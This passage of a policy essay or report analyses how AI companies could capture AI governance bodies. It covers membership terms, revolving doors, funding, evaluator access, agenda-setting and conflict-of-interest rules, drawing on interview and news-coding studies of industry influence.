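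Some writers want citizens' panels to have more power. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. A developer would have to adopt one of the three or give up certain federal contracts.

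Developers would have good reason to try to influence such a council, because a random sample of the public would probably start out in favour of stricter rules. In a poll that Austin cites, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the three months of briefings that members receive before their term begins, and the federal testing centre, CAISI, would probably vet them.

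Those who propose the options also have influence, because Frazier's council would select constitutions but not write them. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures could submit texts. A developer would need only one lenient text among the three winners. If each member had one vote and the three most popular texts won, 26 of the 100 members could guarantee a lenient text a place. Members could prevent this by holding a separate majority vote on each constitution.

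### Terms, dismissal and later jobs

Staggered terms can delay a new president's control of a governance body, much as they delay a new majority owner's control of a company's board. Suppose the president appoints all 15 members to five-year terms, and three terms end each year. A new president would need three years to appoint a majority. If all the terms ended together, the president could appoint a majority in one day.

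Early resignations weaken this protection. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president would fill two seats in a four-year term if all governors served their full terms, but many leave early, so presidents often fill more.

Staggered terms are almost useless if the president can dismiss members at will, because the president could replace eight of the 15 on the first day. A charter could allow dismissal only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and let a court decide disputes. But this would also protect members whom an interest group has won over, since voting for a developer's position is not misconduct. Fixed terms at least ensure that such members eventually leave.

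A single non-renewable term removes the threat of not being reappointed, but every member will soon need another job, and AI companies may offer the best-paid ones. Evidence on this "revolving door" is mixed, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila. Some studies found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later join the industry become more supportive of it in their last year in office.

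Von Knebel suggests that regulators should wait at least two years before working for a company they oversaw. Suppose a departing member could earn $600,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban would cost that member $800,000, so someone who expects to serve four years would need an extra $200,000 a year to make up for it. The body could pay former members during the ban, but legislators may dislike paying people who no longer work for it.

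Bans can also miss the most important jobs. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it, and lobbied for looser rules in the EU's AI Act. A ban limited to companies he had overseen would not have covered Mistral, which was founded the year after he left office.

Disclosure is less burdensome than a ban and deters recruits less. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Nobody could have calculated this without a public register. But the register didn't stop the meetings, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence.

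### Two studies of industry influence on AI policy

Most influence on AI policy does not depend on a seat on a governance body. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees which channels of influence mattered most in the United States. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American civil society organisations, and four with people at European and British ones. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

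The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel. The last column is a judgement about how far membership rules could limit that channel.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What rules on membership could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Let other groups propose items, but not change public debate |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 | Very little |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Exclude academics with industry funding |
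| Withholding or selecting information | 9 | Very little |
| Deference to industry's status | 7 | Add members from other backgrounds |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Nothing |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Cover members, but not the politicians who appoint them |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Keep out members with a reason to delay |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 | Very little |

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of channels before asking about them, so the experts may have mentioned some they would not otherwise have thought of. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they warn that capture may work very differently in international institutions.

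None of the experts thought that companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of governance bodies. This is only weak evidence that seats don't matter, because in early 2024 no American, British or EU body was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Companies now have more reason to care about these structures, and three are designing one themselves.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news reports instead of interviews. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that they associate with capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, between late 2023 and early 2025.

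Two researchers coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences, agreed on final labels and dropped any label that one of them thought had too little evidence. With so much initial disagreement, another team could have reached a rather different total.

The results also depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. For revolving doors, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. Neither set can show how common lobbying is, because journalists seldom see private meetings and may not report routine ones.

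A news report of a mechanism isn't proof of capture either. Birhane and colleagues' list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws, and a company can do both without any regulator siding with it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

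Only four of the 27 mechanisms mainly concern who holds a post or sits on a body: revolving doors, officials who own shares in companies they regulate, outsiders who help to write rules without a mandate, and industry consortia that set standards without other stakeholders. Rules on membership and conflicts of interest can address these four directly, but they can do much less about publicity campaigns, sponsored research or threats to withdraw investment.

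### Money, access, expertise, drafts and agendas

A funder can influence a body without having a vote on it. Fees from drug companies pay for a large part of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. Von Knebel links these fees to faster approvals, but also to more drugs being withdrawn later for safety reasons. Other changes at the agency could explain part of that pattern.

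An AI body would be safer with a compulsory levy, fixed by law for several years, than with voluntary payments. But if one developer paid 40 per cent of the levy, the body would still have reason to fear that the company would leave. The legislature could also cut the levy after developers complained.

A regulator that can test a model only with the developer's permission may hesitate to criticise it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore argues that if developers hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the evaluators cannot reassure rival companies or governments. Giving the regulator a legal right of access, and letting it choose and pay the evaluators, would address this. Even then, the developer's staff would know the system better than the evaluators and could direct them towards its least worrying parts.

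**Scarce expertise.** *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and companies know much more than regulators, and it gives AI as a prime example. Governments can respond by hiring their own experts, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, but developers can usually pay far more than a public body.

**Drafting by staff.** Board members usually amend someone else's draft, and whatever they don't notice stays in. Wei and colleagues report that companies have helped fund posts for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told them that such expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could make the resulting laws better or weaker.

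An AI body should therefore pay its own staff and publish who contributed to each draft. It could also copy Peru's telecoms and energy regulators, which publish the comments they receive and explain why they accepted or rejected them. However, companies can submit more comments than a small public-interest group could check.

**Setting the agenda.** Whoever decides the order of votes can sometimes decide the result. Suppose the 15-seat board has three options for a new kind of AI model, and its three groups of five rank them as follows:

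| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | No new rule | Audits | Licences |
| Governments | Audits | Licences | No new rule |
| Public members | Licences | No new rule | Audits |

The public members put audits last because they think a weak audit would create false confidence. A chair who wants no new rule can get that result by having the board choose first between audits and licences. Audits win by ten votes to five, then lose to no new rule by the same margin. A chair who wants licences can have the board choose first between audits and no new rule. No new rule wins that vote, then loses to licences.

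Members who see what the chair is doing can vote tactically. In the first case, the governments could vote for licences in the first round, because licences would then defeat the option of having no new rule, which the governments like least. A charter could also let the members decide the order of the votes or require that it be drawn by lot. Neither rule removes the underlying problem, because each option loses to one of the others.

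Voting procedures cannot control how people frame an issue before it reaches the board. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would let China win, or steering them towards technical details that few outsiders could dispute. One remedy is to involve other groups before anyone writes a proposal. Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence for its hearings, though an AI body that did this would have to decide whom to pay.

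### Whether strict conflict rules exclude the experts

Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave an AI body without people who understand the technology. Even critics of the industry often have ties to it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of such critics at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large percentage had. A ban on anyone with past ties would exclude these critics as well as the industry's defenders.

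The objection is much stronger for staff than for voting members. Suppose 1,000 people can properly judge a safety test for the most capable models, and 900 of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A lifetime ban would leave 100, which is plenty for the five public seats but too few for a technical staff of 300. Founders could apply the strict rule to public members and a looser one to staff, who might have to sell their shares and not work on their former employer's models for two years.

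Past jobs create a different conflict from present income. A former engineer may still sympathise with old colleagues, but no longer loses money when the board delays their model. Rules on shares also need to allow some indirect holdings, because many pension funds own shares in Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. Banning all indirect holdings would exclude much of the public, including many people chosen by lot.

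Lenient rules also have drawbacks. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines, had only four ethicists among its 52 members. Von Knebel reports that the group dropped the idea of "red lines" for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and that one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Some of the other members may have had no ties to industry, so the number of ethicists doesn't show how many votes companies had.

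How well conflict-of-interest rules work also depends on who applies them. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that government ethics offices review conflicts less rigorously for AI than for older fields, because they don't know the variety of jobs in AI companies. For example, an ethics officer might not realise that a candidate's consulting firm gets most of its work from one developer. Ethics offices would therefore need some knowledge of the AI industry to screen out experts with conflicts.
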